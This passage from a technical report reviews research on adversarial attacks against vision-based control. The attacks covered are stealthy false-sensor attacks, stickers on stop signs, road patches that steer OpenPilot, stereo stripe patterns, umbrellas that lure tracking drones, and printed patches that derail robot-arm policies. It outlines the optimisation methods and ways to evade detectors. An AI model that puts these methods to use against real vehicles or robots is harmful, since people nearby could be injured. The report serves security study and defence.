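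The other is a closed loop that converges quickly, which looks odd at first because engineers want exactly that. In a nonlinear plant, the attacker's estimate of the true state is never perfect, so the false state goes slightly wrong in every frame. The controller treats these mistakes as disturbances and corrects them. In the one-state plant, a mistake of 0.001 per frame in the same direction would shift the readings by at most 0.002 with the strong controller, but by up to 0.02 with the weak one. A fast loop thus cleans up the attacker's errors and makes the readings look more normal. (For a linear plant with a linear controller, the attacker can use the same design whatever the controller.)

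Strong stabilisation still helps against bounded errors, as the earlier comparison of the two controllers showed. But it does nothing against a false state, because the true deviation is r − d and the controller affects only r.

These results are not a reason to weaken controllers, because the weak controller lets the one-state plant drift just as far and handles ordinary errors worse. The theorems give conditions under which stealthy attacks exist, but as Khazraei and colleagues point out, they do not show that a system outside those conditions is safe. The same caution applies to their remark that a less accurate perception network improves resilience. When the perception error is large, the proof that the attack stays stealthy no longer holds, but the defender still has no guarantee of detecting it.

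Whether a stealthy attack can do damage depends more on the plant than on the controller. If deviations shrink by 20% per frame without control, an error that leaves no residual must also shrink by 20% per frame, and it soon disappears. To keep the plant off target, the attacker would have to produce residuals continually. Khazraei and Pajic cite earlier work showing that when an attacker controls all the sensors of a linear plant, a damaging stealthy attack is possible if and only if the plant is open-loop unstable. Open-loop stability may plausibly protect nonlinear plants too, but Khazraei and colleagues leave the proof for later.

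### A pendulum and a car

Khazraei and colleagues tested the attack in simulation on a pendulum balanced upright. One network estimated its angle from camera images, and another, trained by reinforcement learning, computed a torque from images and a reading of the pendulum's rotation speed. The attacker replaced each image with one showing the pendulum at the false angle and changed the speed reading to match. The gap between the true and false angles began at 0.001 radians, or 0.06 degrees, and the pendulum still left the safe region. According to their equations, a gap that small grows to about 30 degrees in roughly two seconds.

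The theorem's conditions held as long as the attacker's estimate of the true state was off by less than 0.051. With an error of 0.05, the residuals looked the same as without an attack, and larger errors made the attack easier to detect. A simpler attack that computed the gap from the plant's equations alone, without estimating the true state, also left the residuals looking normal. In Khazraei and Pajic's pendulum test, which used ordinary sensors instead of a camera, the pendulum fell over but the distribution of the residuals did not change.

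The second simulation was of a lane-keeping car travelling at 25 metres per second. The attacker shifted each camera image sideways by a few pixels and falsified the heading sensor. The false state started one millimetre and 0.001 radians away from the true one. The car drifted left or right depending on the sign of this initial difference.

Two standard detectors monitored the readings. One flagged large residuals, and the other added up small ones over time. The researchers set both to raise false alarms 5% of the time. Over 1,000 runs, the average number of alarms was the same during the attack as before it.

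The pendulum falls so fast that an observer has almost no time to notice, but the car drifts much more slowly. Based on the published figures, the gap grows by a steady 2.5 centimetres per second, so a 1.8-metre-wide car would take 34 seconds to reach the edge of a 3.5-metre lane. That is long enough for a passenger to look out of the window and see the drift.

### What the attacker needs

The theorems assume a very capable attacker, who knows the plant's equations and, for the strongest results in nonlinear plants, has a good estimate of its current state. The attacker may also need to falsify more than the camera images. If the car's heading sensor had stayed accurate in the simulation, its readings would have contradicted the images. In a linear plant, the attacker needs to control only the sensors that measure the unstable part of the motion, so one such sensor that the attacker doesn't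 control could expose the attack.

The attacker must also have access to the image data. Khazraei and colleagues doubt that manipulating the scene outside the vehicle could produce the right image in every frame. They suggest that an attacker could alter the camera's firmware or intercept the link between the camera and the controller.

Most importantly, the falsified images need not be close to the real ones. Sliding a whole photograph sideways, for instance, is a large change under both of the usual norms. The theorems therefore concern falsified perception in general. They show that damaging false images exist, but not that an attacker could get the same effect from a network by changing each pixel slightly.

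A perturbation budget can stop the attack early. If no allowed perturbation can move the reading by more than 0.1, the false state in the one-state plant can grow for only 25 frames from a start of 0.001. The plant is then about 0.1 from its target, and the attacker must either hold the false state there, which produces residuals of 0.02 per frame, or let the controller bring the plant back. But the limit depends on how sensitive the network is. Under a budget of 8/255, the linear lane-position model described earlier could misjudge the car's position by more than the 0.85 metres between the car and the edge of its lane. With a network that sensitive, small perturbations might be able to keep the false state growing until the car leaves its lane, provided the attacker could also falsify the heading sensor. Neither of the camera simulations tested this, because in both the attacker replaced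 the whole image.

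## Attacks on cars, from a printed pattern to the vehicle's path

An attacker who cannot access a car's image data can still change what its camera sees with a sticker, a printed poster or projected light. The attacker has to choose the pattern in advance, so it must work at many distances and angles and in different lighting. It must also fool the network for long enough to affect the car's motion. By 2017 researchers had shown that physical patterns could fool a network, but tests of the effect on a whole car came later.

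### One pattern for many views

A perturbation computed for a single image often stops working when the camera moves. In the linear lane-position model described earlier, a perturbation that matches the signs of the weights shifts the estimate by 0.96 metres. If that pattern moves one pixel to the side, each of its values is multiplied by a different weight, and when the signs of the weights are random, it affects the estimate no more than random noise does.

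Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by optimising over many simulated views at once. They called the method expectation over transformation:

maximise over x′ the average, over random views t, of [ log P(target | t(x′)) − λ · distance(t(x′), t(x)) ]

Here x is the original picture, x′ is the altered one, and t is a random transformation such as a rotation, a change of brightness or added camera noise. P is the probability that the network assigns to the attacker's chosen label. The distance term keeps the altered picture similar to the original, and λ sets the weight of that term. At each step the program draws new random transformations, averages the resulting gradients and adjusts the altered picture. For a solid object, x is the pattern on its surface and t is a computer rendering of the object from a random angle.

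A pattern that works from many views is weaker in each of them. Suppose the pattern in the lane-position model may land up to one pixel off in any direction, giving nine possible positions. The best single pattern sets each value by a majority vote among the nine weights that might multiply it. This pattern shifts the estimate by about 0.26 metres, so the attacker needs almost four times the budget to restore the 0.96-metre shift. Athalye and colleagues report that real networks also generally take larger perturbations to fool over a wider range of views.

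They 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball with altered surfaces and photographed each 100 times from different sides. An ImageNet classifier labelled the turtle "rifle", the attacker's choice, in 82% of the photographs and "turtle" in 2%. It labelled the baseball "espresso" in 59% and correctly in 10%. The simulated views covered every rotation, large changes in brightness, and errors in the printed colours, but the longest camera distance was only a fifth greater than the shortest. The method gives no guarantee outside the views it simulates, and a stop sign looks ten times as large from 4 metres as from 40.

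### Stickers on stop signs

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to full-size road signs. They combined simulated views with real photographs taken at different distances and angles, confined the changes to the surface of the sign, and penalised colours that a printer cannot reproduce. They attacked two sign classifiers they had built, one trained on American signs and the other mostly on German ones. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier reported a particular speed limit.

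| Pattern on the stop sign | Classifier | Success from fixed positions | Success from a moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the whole sign | American signs | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti words | American signs | 66.67% | Not reported |
| Black and white stickers | American signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers | German signs | 80% | 87.5% |

The fixed positions were between 1.5 and 12 metres from the sign, at angles of up to 60 degrees. For the moving tests, the researchers filmed with a phone from a car travelling at up to 32 km/h and classified every tenth frame.

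These patterns change a small area by a large amount, because a camera may not register a change of one or two brightness steps on a real object. A sign 30 pixels across fills about 0.1% of a frame of 1,280 by 720 pixels, but the brightness within it can change by almost any amount. Such changes can exceed a budget of 8/255, so robust accuracy measured with that budget does not cover these attacks. People can see the pattern, so the attacker relies on them ignoring it. Eykholt and colleagues made their stickers look like graffiti because drivers are used to seeing vandalised signs.

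Researchers disputed from the start whether such stickers threatened cars. A car needs an object detector to find the sign in the whole image before it can read it. Eykholt and colleagues had cropped every image by hand. When they cropped at random but kept most of the sign in view, the attack's success rate fell to 70% on the American classifier and 60% on the German one. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) soon appeared in reply. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), which puts the pattern on the camera instead of the sign, recounts the exchange and notes that results on digital images often don't hold for physical objects. Eykholt and colleagues later reported that an improved version of their method did fool detectors.

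### From a missed sign to a missed stop

A car can still stop at a sign that its detector misses in many frames. The detector draws a box round each object it recognises in a frame, and a tracker links the boxes from one frame to the next. A planner then chooses where to stop, and a controller applies the brakes. The tracker typically confirms a sign after three or four consecutive detections and drops it only after several consecutive misses. Brief misses therefore have little effect, much as feedback damps a brief misreading of the car's position.

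Suppose the car travels at 25 mph (40 km/h), can recognise a sign from 40 metres, and needs 10 metres to stop. It has 2.7 seconds to detect the sign, or 54 frames at 20 frames per second. If an attack hides the sign in a random half of those frames, the car still has about an 85% chance of detecting it in four frames in a row.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested how attacks on signs affect the whole driving system, whereas earlier studies had counted only how often the detector missed the sign. They printed full-size altered signs for five combinations of attack and detector, including Eykholt and colleagues' method. They filmed each sign from the driver's side of the road at distances from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often the detector recognised it in each of nine distance ranges. A simulated car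 then drove towards a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph, and the simulator deleted detections at random to match the measured rates. The simulation was closed-loop, with the tracker, planner and controller responding to the remaining detections.

The attacks had hidden the sign in 5% to 71% of frames, or about 45% on average. The simulated car still stopped every time.

The attacks had failed at the distances where they needed to work. A car travelling at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to stop, so an attack has to make the detector lose track of the sign before the car gets that close. Under one attack, the detector YOLO v3 still recognised the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. At that rate, the chance of it missing the sign in six consecutive frames, starting from any given frame, is less than one in a million.

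The averages were misleading too. The highest, 71.2%, came from Eykholt and colleagues' method against an older detector, YOLO v2. That detector never recognised an ordinary stop sign beyond 20 metres, but every miss at those distances was counted as a success for the attack. Between 10 and 20 metres, it recognised the altered sign slightly more often than the ordinary one. The stickers made the sign harder to detect only within 10 metres, where a car at 25 mph can hardly stop in time.

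### Redesigning the attack around the car

Wang and colleagues traced the failures to two design choices in the attacks. The first was to optimise the patterns over sign sizes drawn evenly from a range, although an approaching car's camera records a sign at small sizes more often than at large ones. A sign's width in the image is inversely proportional to its distance, so at constant speed the number of frames in which it has width s is proportional to 1/s². A sign that is 30 pixels wide at 40 metres and 300 pixels wide at 4 metres stays below 60 pixels for the first 20 metres, which is 56% of the approach. Only 11% of sizes drawn evenly between 30 and 300 pixels would be below 60.

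The earlier patterns were also optimised over too wide a range of distances. Fooling the detector doesn't help the attacker when the car is too close to stop before the line, or when it is too far away for the detector to recognise even an ordinary sign. Wang and colleagues therefore optimised only over the distances in between. The next table gives the share of ten simulated runs in which the car passed the stop line. It leaves out the cases in which the car also ran an unaltered sign.

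| Detector | Speed | Original attack | Redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLO v3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| YOLO v3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLO v5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| YOLO v5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| YOLO v5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

The average rise was about 70 percentage points with both corrections, compared with 20 from correcting only the mix of sizes and 28 from correcting only the range of distances, so the two changes worked much better together. The 10% figure also depended on an extra adjustment to smooth the pattern. A faster car is easier to attack because it has to start braking farther from the sign, where the sign looks small and the patterns work best.

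Missed detections increased much less than violations did. Against YOLO v5, the share of frames in which the detector missed the sign rose from 41% to 62%, while violations at 35 mph rose from none to all ten runs. A benchmark that counts only missed frames would have shown a moderate improvement in the attack.

The original attacks' 0% success rate depends partly on the car's settings. When Wang and colleagues varied the tracker and the brakes, the original attack on YOLO v5 at 35 mph caused violations in 18% of runs on average, and in half of the runs with one combination of settings. All of these violations occurred with gentle braking of 3.4 metres per second squared. At that rate, a car travelling at 35 mph needs 36 metres to stop instead of about 20, so the attack only has to work at long range.

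A T-shirt pattern designed to hide a pedestrian did better than the sign attacks even in its original form. The collision rate was 47% with the original pattern and 82% after the redesign. The published comparison has no figures for an ordinary T-shirt, so some of those collisions might have happened without the pattern.

The simulation may also have underestimated the attacks, because it deleted detections independently in each frame. Consecutive frames of a real video look alike, so real misses probably come in runs, and a tracker drops a sign after a run of misses. Despite these doubts, the simulation shows that the share of frames fooled poorly predicts what the car will do.

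### Commercial cars and signs they remember

The networks in these tests were public. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues, from the same laboratory at the University of California, Irvine, tried the attacks on cars that people can buy. They tested four models from 2023 and 2024, from a list of five made by Tesla, Toyota, Nissan, Mazda and Hyundai. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, they do not reveal which four they tested or which result belongs to which car.

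The researchers had no access to the cars' networks, so they used three published attacks to compute patterns on two public detectors and relied on the patterns also working on the cars. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limits (one could do both), which made 30 combinations of attack, public detector, sign and car. The researchers drove each car past the altered sign three times and checked whether the dashboard showed the sign when it should have.

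Only two of the 30 combinations worked (6.67%), whereas the original papers had reported transfer rates averaging 51.6% between research networks. Both successes hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs, so a manufacturer cannot infer from a low average that its own car is safe. One of the two used Eykholt and colleagues' method, which had transferred between research networks in less than a fifth of cases. A newer attack that had previously fooled an unidentified commercial car did not fool any of these four.

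Wang and colleagues also found that three of the four cars store a detected sign by its location. They showed each parked car a sign for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute, and then drove past where it had been. The three cars responded as if the sign were still there, and deleted it from memory only after passing that location. An ordinary tracker would have dropped the sign within about three seconds.

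Memory makes signs harder to hide and easier to fake. Suppose a car has n independent chances to recognise a sign as it approaches and remembers any sign it recognises, and the attack succeeds at each chance with probability p. Hiding a real sign requires success every time, which has probability pⁿ, while faking one requires at least one success, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With five chances and p = 0.5 for both attacks, hiding works 3% of the time and faking 97%. When Wang and colleagues recalculated published results with memory included, the success rates of some hiding attacks fell from a reported 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to the network.

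Wang and colleagues suggest that memory is a major reason for the low success rate on commercial cars, but it cannot be the only one. The one car without memory resisted all six attacks, and the car that was fooled twice has memory. Most of the patterns probably failed to transfer. The car tests covered only hiding, so the advantage for faking has been calculated but not yet measured.

The test speed may also have worked against the attacks. The cars travelled at 5 mph, the limit in the rooftop car park used for the tests, and began about 50 metres from the sign, so they had 22 seconds to recognise it, compared with 4.5 seconds at 25 mph. The researchers recorded what the dashboard displayed, not whether a car braked.

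### A dirty patch on the road

A lane-centring system steers continuously, rather than making a single decision as a car does at a sign. It detects the lane lines, draws a path between them and adjusts the steering to follow it. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) attacked the system in OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance product that owners can add to many ordinary cars. Their pattern looks like a road repair with dirty marks on it. It leaves the real lane lines visible but makes the network detect a lane that bends to one side.

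Fooling the network on a single frame is almost harmless because OpenPilot limits how fast the steering can change. At 45 mph (72 km/h), one wrong frame moves the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres before the next frame arrives. But if the network errs in the same direction on every frame, the steering angle keeps growing, the heading changes faster and faster, and the car drifts further with each frame. According to the lane-keeping equations earlier in this report, 20 such frames in a row, or one second, would move the car sideways by roughly 0.9 metres.

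Feedback complicates the attacker's task. Once the car starts to turn, the camera sees the patch from a new position, so a pattern optimised for the original path may stop working. Sato and colleagues therefore included the car's motion in the optimisation. For each candidate pattern, their program computed the steering response, used a bicycle model to predict where the car would go, and warped a recorded image to show the road from there. It repeated this for each frame, then adjusted the pattern to bend the whole path.

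They compared this method with a simpler one that optimised the patch over random shifts and angles around a single frame, following Athalye and colleagues. With a 36-metre patch, this method succeeded in 100% of cases and the simpler one in 50%. With a 12-metre patch, the rates were 66% and 0%. Drawing false white lane lines in the same area succeeded in 54% of cases at 36 metres and 2.5% at 12 metres. Simulating many views is evidently not enough when the attack itself changes the camera's later views.

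The main evaluation used 40 recorded drives and attacked each one twice, once to steer the car left and once to steer it right. An attack counted as a success if it moved the car out of its lane within 2.5 seconds, the researchers' figure for a driver's average reaction time to a road hazard. Leaving the lane took a sideways shift of 0.735 metres on a highway and 0.285 metres on a narrower local road. Success rates were 97.5% to 100%, depending on how faint the pattern was, and the car left its lane after an average of about 0.9 seconds. If the drift were the first warning, a driver would be too late even if they reacted in half the average time.

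Drivers might take over earlier if the patch looked suspicious. In a survey of 100 people, fewer than 25% said they would take over before the attack began, even with the most visible pattern. With the two fainter patterns, fewer than 15% said they would have taken over 2.5 seconds before the car left its lane, about the same as for a clean patch. At the standard setting, the largest change in brightness was 20% of full scale, more than six times the usual perturbation budget for CIFAR-10.

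Sato and colleagues then tested the stages between the pattern and the crash in separate experiments. They printed the road and the patch at one-twelfth scale and filmed them with OpenPilot's own camera. OpenPilot's steering command was 24.5 degrees to the left, close to the attack's target of 23.4 degrees, and it stayed between 20 and 24 degrees in 12 lighting conditions. In a driving simulator, the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck in every run, from 18 starting positions.

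In the last experiment, a real Toyota Camry drove at 45 km/h on a dead-end road with cardboard boxes beside its lane. Instead of putting a patch on the road, the researchers fed the network's false output from the simulator into OpenPilot. The car hit the boxes in all ten attacked runs and none of the ten control runs. Its collision warning sounded in half of the attacked runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact. The automatic emergency brake never engaged. The lane-departure warning did not sound because it uses the same lane detector that the attack had fooled.

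This is strong evidence that a false lane can cause a crash faster than a driver can intervene, though nobody drove a real car over a printed patch. The attack required full knowledge of the network, although patterns computed for one version of OpenPilot worked on other versions 63% of the time on average. The lane detector dates from December 2019, and the results do not show how current commercial systems would respond.

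### Stripes that fool two cameras

In September 2026, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, described an attack that needs no gradients and does not start from a neural network at all. It exploits the geometry of stereo cameras, which estimate distance by comparing two images taken side by side. An object appears at slightly different positions in the two images, and the difference, called the disparity, is larger for nearby objects:

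distance = focal length × camera separation / disparity

The software has to match each point in the left image to a point in the right. *DepthVanish* (2025) explains why a repeating pattern makes this ambiguous. If stripes repeat every s pixels, a disparity that is off by any multiple of s matches almost as well as the true one.

Suppose the focal length multiplied by the camera separation is 84 pixel-metres. An object 7 metres away then has a disparity of 12 pixels. If the object has stripes that repeat every 4 pixels, disparities of 8 and 16 pixels also fit, which correspond to distances of 10.5 and 5.25 metres. Bhupathiraju and colleagues trace the flaw to the way stereo cameras sample a scene into pixels and to the calibration of the two images. When several matches fit almost equally well, small differences in sampling or calibration could plausibly determine which one the software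 picks.

The researchers found the weakness in two conventional matching algorithms, three deep-learning models, a system that combines stereo images with laser measurements, and two commercial cameras. On one of the cameras, an attacker could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres further away or 12 metres closer. The weakness is best described as a flaw in the sensor's geometry that the learned models share. According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), the problem can also arise without an attacker, for example from the regular spacing of a fence.

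In the driving test, the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, which made part of it appear closer than it was. Half a second of this was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used autonomous-driving framework, and the direct danger of such braking is a collision from behind. At 40 km/h, the highest speed in their simulations, a car travels 5.6 metres in half a second.

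Earlier work gives a mixed picture of how easy such attacks are. *DoubleStar* (2021) used two light sources that stereo software mistook for a single nearby obstacle. In *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025), an optimised texture on an object's surface made learned stereo models miss obstacles and led to faulty path planning. But when *DepthVanish* tried plain repetition within a patch, the estimated distance to an object 7 metres away was 7.1 metres, so simple stripes evidently do not always work. The difference might lie in how a pattern lines up with the camera's pixels, or in the models the researchers tested.

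### What turns a wrong output into a wrong manoeuvre

| Attack | Error the attacker has to cause | How long it has to last | Closest test to a real attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding a stop sign | The car does not accept the sign until it is too late to brake | About 2.7 seconds in the 25 mph example | Printed signs and four commercial cars, with the dashboard display as the result |
| Road patch | The detected lane bends the same way in frame after frame | About 0.9 seconds | Real car with a false network output |
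| Stereo pattern | An obstacle appears too close | 0.5 seconds | Pattern projected onto a real vehicle |

How long the error must last depends largely on whether the attacker wants to prevent an action or cause one. An attack that prevents a stop must keep the car from detecting the sign at every opportunity, while one that causes emergency braking only has to last until the software triggers the brakes. Attacks on steering fall in between, because the car can still correct its path after a wrong frame but drifts further the longer the errors continue.

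An error lasts long enough only if the pattern keeps working as the car moves, so attackers who modelled the car did much better than those who modelled only the network. The redesigned sign attacks used the braking distance, and the road patch used the predicted path. Braking distances and steering geometry are easy to find out, so the poor results of the earlier sign attacks are weak evidence that cars are safe from a well-designed one. Access to the network is harder to get, and the low transfer rate on commercial cars suggests that such access still matters a great deal.

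Even a lasting error may do no harm if another part of the car can override it, but that part needs its own source of information. The Camry's lane-departure warning failed because it had none. The emergency brake did not depend on the lane detector but still never engaged. Sato and colleagues suggest that Toyota had set the brake to act only when a collision was extremely likely, to avoid braking for false alarms. A more sensitive brake might have stopped the Camry before it hit the boxes, but would also be easier to trigger with half a second of projected stripes.

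## Attacks on drones and robot arms

A car's tracker confirms a sign over several frames, and OpenPilot limits how fast the steering can change, so one wrong output does little harm. Many drones and robot arms have fewer such safeguards between the network and the motors. A drone that follows a person estimates distance from the size of the person's box in the image, and flies forwards or backwards to keep that size constant. A vision-language-action model is a network that maps camera images and a verbal instruction to robot actions. A robot arm run by one has no separate tracker or planner. At each step, the network outputs seven numbers that set how the hand moves, turns and grips.

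These machines also change their own view quickly. When a drone halves its distance to a person, the person's height in the image doubles. A robot arm moves its hand into the picture, shifts the objects it is handling, and often carries a second camera on its wrist, which moves with the arm. To keep fooling the network, an adversarial pattern has to work on these new views too.

### A drone that closes in on an umbrella

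In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) designed an attack that uses a drone's feedback loop to bring it closer to the person it is following. When an operator selects a person to follow, the tracking network stores a picture of that person and the size of the box around them. It then draws a new box in every frame. If the box shrinks, the controller treats the person as further away and flies the drone closer. In the attack, the person opens a patterned umbrella and points it at the drone, and the network draws its box around a small part of the pattern. The drone approaches until the box is back to its original size.

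A little geometry gives the distance at which it stops. An object of height s at distance d has height fs/d in the image, where f is the camera's focal length. Suppose the drone starts at distance d₀ from a person of height h, and the pattern then confines the box to a share r of the umbrella's height u. The box regains its original size when f·r·u/d = f·h/d₀, so the drone stops at

d = r · (u/h) · d₀

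If the person crouches so that the umbrella is as tall as they were before, a box half the umbrella's height brings the drone from 12 metres to 6. To bring the drone within half a metre, the box has to shrink to about 4% of that height.

A pattern that always produces a box of the same relative size therefore makes the drone settle at the wrong distance, much as a persistent error does in the one-state plant. The drone comes all the way in only if r keeps falling as it approaches. To achieve this, Xie and colleagues simulated the approach while optimising the pattern, much as the designer of a road patch predicts the car's path. Their program moved a virtual camera closer in steps, rendered the umbrella at each distance, and adjusted the pattern so that the box stayed small enough to draw the drone to the next step. As the drone nears the finished pattern, the camera resolves finer detail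 and the network tracks a smaller and smaller part of the umbrella.

The researchers printed umbrellas and tested them on a drone they had built, with four tracking networks whose weights they knew, and then on three commercial drones. The distances in the table are the range of a net gun (9 metres), the range of the *DoubleStar* light attack (6 metres), and the distance at which a person can hit the drone with the umbrella (0.5 metres).

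| Drone and pattern | Starting distance | Trials | Within 9 m | Within 6 m | Within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own drone, no simulated approach (four networks) | 6 to 12 m | 7 per network | 100% | 86% to 100% | 0% |
| Own drone, simulated approach (two networks) | 6 to 12 m | 7 per network | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 10 | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | 10 | Already within | Already within | 60% |
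| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | 10 | Already within | Already within | 80% |

The last column matters most in the tests on their own drone. Some of those trials started within 9 metres, so the drone met the first criterion before the attack began. Starting distance doesn't explain the jump from 0% to 100% at half a metre, which is strong evidence that simulating the approach keeps the drone moving closer.

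Instead of flying the drone in those tests, an experimenter carried it along the ground for safety, moving towards the umbrella until the box had regained its original size. This fairly tests where the loop would settle, but it leaves out flight speed, delay and overshoot. Seven successes in seven trials are also compatible with a true success rate of around 60%.

### What fooled the commercial drones

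The commercial drones were tested in flight. In one recorded flight, the DJI Mini 4 Pro was moving forwards at 5 metres per second and descending at 2.5, a combined speed that would cover 12 metres in just over two seconds. Xie and colleagues suspect that the two lighter drones crashed more often because they lack the Mini 4 Pro's checks on tracking quality, and so chase the "shrunken" target at high speed. The lighter drones also started much closer. With only ten flights per drone, none of the rates is precise. Six successes in ten are consistent with any true rate from about 26% to 88%.

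Only one umbrella fooled these drones. Its pattern, which looks like a standing person, came from a network called MixFormer, without the simulated approach. The progressive design, the most original part of the attack, has therefore worked only on networks whose weights the attacker had. Xie and colleagues argue that an attacker could buy the same drone and reverse-engineer its network, which is possible, but they did not do this themselves.

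It is also unclear how far the commercial result depends on an adversarial pattern, because a tracker following a person might treat a picture of a small person as its target. Xie and colleagues tested this by digitally adding a photograph of the target to the umbrella in recorded video. On a score that rewards small, confident boxes, the photograph averaged 36.0%, slightly above patterns optimised without the simulated approach (33.9%) and well below those optimised with it (53.6%). The photograph did much worse when the person and the place both changed. The commercial tests did not include an umbrella with an ordinary picture of a person, which would have been the most useful comparison, but the failure of the other umbrellas does show that a colourful pattern alone is not enough.

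Attackers can also optimise the pattern against software meant to detect the attack, at least when they know how that software works. One detector, PercepGuard, checks whether the box moves and changes shape like a pedestrian's. It raised an alarm in 60.7% of cases under the basic attack, but in only 2.8% once Xie and colleagues had added a human-like box shape to the pattern's objectives. Another detector, which also estimates the person's pose, still raised an alarm 52.4% of the time, but an ordinary umbrella set it off 66.3% of the time, which would make it hard to use in the rain. These tests used recorded video, with the pattern added digitally.

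### A printed patch in front of a robot arm

A patch beside a robot arm can stay in view for the whole task, so it can cause an error in every frame. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who sees only the first few dozen frames of a run, computes one patch from them, and leaves it in place. The optimised patch shifts the network's attention away from the objects named in the instruction and steers the hand towards a sharply curved path.

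In a set of long simulated tasks, the patch usually changed the commanded direction of the arm's hand by 30 to 60 degrees on the first frame in which it appeared.

Wang and colleagues then printed an 18-centimetre square patch and mounted it facing the camera above a real robot arm controlled by OpenVLA, an open model with seven billion weights. They ran 50 trials of each task with the patch and 50 without. The patch cut the arm's success rate from 72% to 12% at putting a bottle into a pot, and from 58% to 8% at moving a toy tiger from one bowl to another.

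These drops are too large to be due to chance, and they are the best hardware evidence so far that a patch can disable such a policy. But the attacker needed partial access to the model, including its attention maps, and the policy already failed in 28% and 42% of trials without a patch. The patch also added a large square card to the scene as well as an optimised pattern. An ordinary card might have caused some of the failures simply by making the scene unfamiliar.

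### The pattern or the strange object

Two other studies from 2026 included a control patch that was not optimised to cause failure. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used an image-generating network to make patches that look like ordinary pictures and push the arm towards an action the attacker chose, such as staying still. Its control was a normal-looking picture without the attack. *One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) placed a 25-centimetre patch under the object the robot had to handle, and used a random pattern as its control.

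Both studies used LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for robot arms. Liu and colleagues tested two vision-language-action models and three "world action models", which also learn to predict how the scene will change. They ran 400 trials for each policy under each condition. The table gives average success rates. Liu and colleagues optimised two patches, and the table uses the one that worked better on average.

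| Policy | Study | No patch | Unoptimised patch | Optimised patch | What the attacker used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Han and colleagues | 76.5% | 60.5% | 0% | The policy's gradients |
| OpenVLA | Han and colleagues | 76.5% | 60.5% | 14.0% | The policy's outputs only |
| π0-FAST | Han and colleagues | 85.5% | 79.2% | 0% | Either |
| FastWAM | Liu and colleagues | 95.5% | 62.3% | 32.5% | The policy's gradients |
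| LaWAM | Liu and colleagues | 99.0% | 92.3% | 36.8% | FastWAM's gradients |
| Cosmos Policy | Liu and colleagues | 98.5% | 86.0% | 38.8% | FastWAM's gradients |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Liu and colleagues | 96.3% | 87.5% | 50.0% | FastWAM's gradients |
| π0 | Liu and colleagues | 93.0% | 76.3% | 26.0% | FastWAM's gradients |

A random patch showing a harmless picture lowered OpenVLA's success rate by 16 percentage points, and optimising the patch with the policy's gradients lowered it by another 60.5. For FastWAM, the random patch lowered success by 33 points and optimisation by another 30. On the tasks that test spatial relations, one of the two optimised patches was no more effective than the random patch: it reduced FastWAM's success from 98% to 58%, while the random patch reduced it to 55%.

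The usual "attack success rate" doesn't separate failures caused by the attack from other failures, because it counts every failed run as a success for the attack. An older black-box method that Han and colleagues tested for comparison had an attack success rate of 42.3% on OpenVLA. The policy failed 39.5% of the time with the harmless picture and 23.5% with no patch, so optimising the patch added less than three percentage points to the failure rate.

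These controls make the real-arm result more convincing. If an ordinary card had removed about a third of the real arm's successes, as the random patch did with FastWAM, the arm would have succeeded in about 47% and 38% of trials instead of 12% and 8%. This is only a rough check, because the real arm had a different policy and scene, but the adversarial pattern probably accounts for most of the drop.

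### Five policies, one patch

The optimised patch from Liu and colleagues transferred to all four policies that were not used to design it, lowering their success rates by 37 to 56 points more than a random patch did. The extra drop was smaller for FastWAM, the policy used to compute the patch, partly because its success rate with the random patch was already lower.

The attack transferred much better than the sign attacks did on commercial cars. One reason may be that Liu and colleagues used the patch to push the values inside FastWAM, just before it computes an action, as far as possible from their values without the patch, rather than toward a particular wrong action. Another possible reason is that all five policies perform the same benchmark tasks in the same simulator and probably learned from similar demonstrations. The attack might transfer less well to a robot that a company trained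 on its own data, because that robot's policy could differ from FastWAM as much as commercial sign readers differ from research ones.

The patch's position mattered as much as its pattern. When Liu and colleagues moved the same patch to fixed spots elsewhere on the table, the robot's success rate rose to between 50% and 91%, depending on the policy and the spot. They also tried six tasks that involve two objects, with the patch under the second. Only 7 of 300 runs succeeded, and in 265 of the 293 failures the robot had already handled the first object correctly. The arm's own motion may strengthen the attack, since the patch takes up more of the wrist camera's view as the hand approaches. Neither test included a random patch for comparison, so an unfamiliar surface under the object could explain part of the effect.

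Without using gradients, Han and colleagues needed about 205,000 queries to make each patch at the standard setting. At ten queries per second, this takes nearly six hours, which is practical with a copy of the model but not with a working robot in somebody else's factory. The attack also depends on the size of the patch. With full access to the model, a patch covering 2% of the image caused failure in 77% of runs, and one covering 5% did so in 99%, but patches covering 1% or less had a modest effect.

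### A failed task is not an accident

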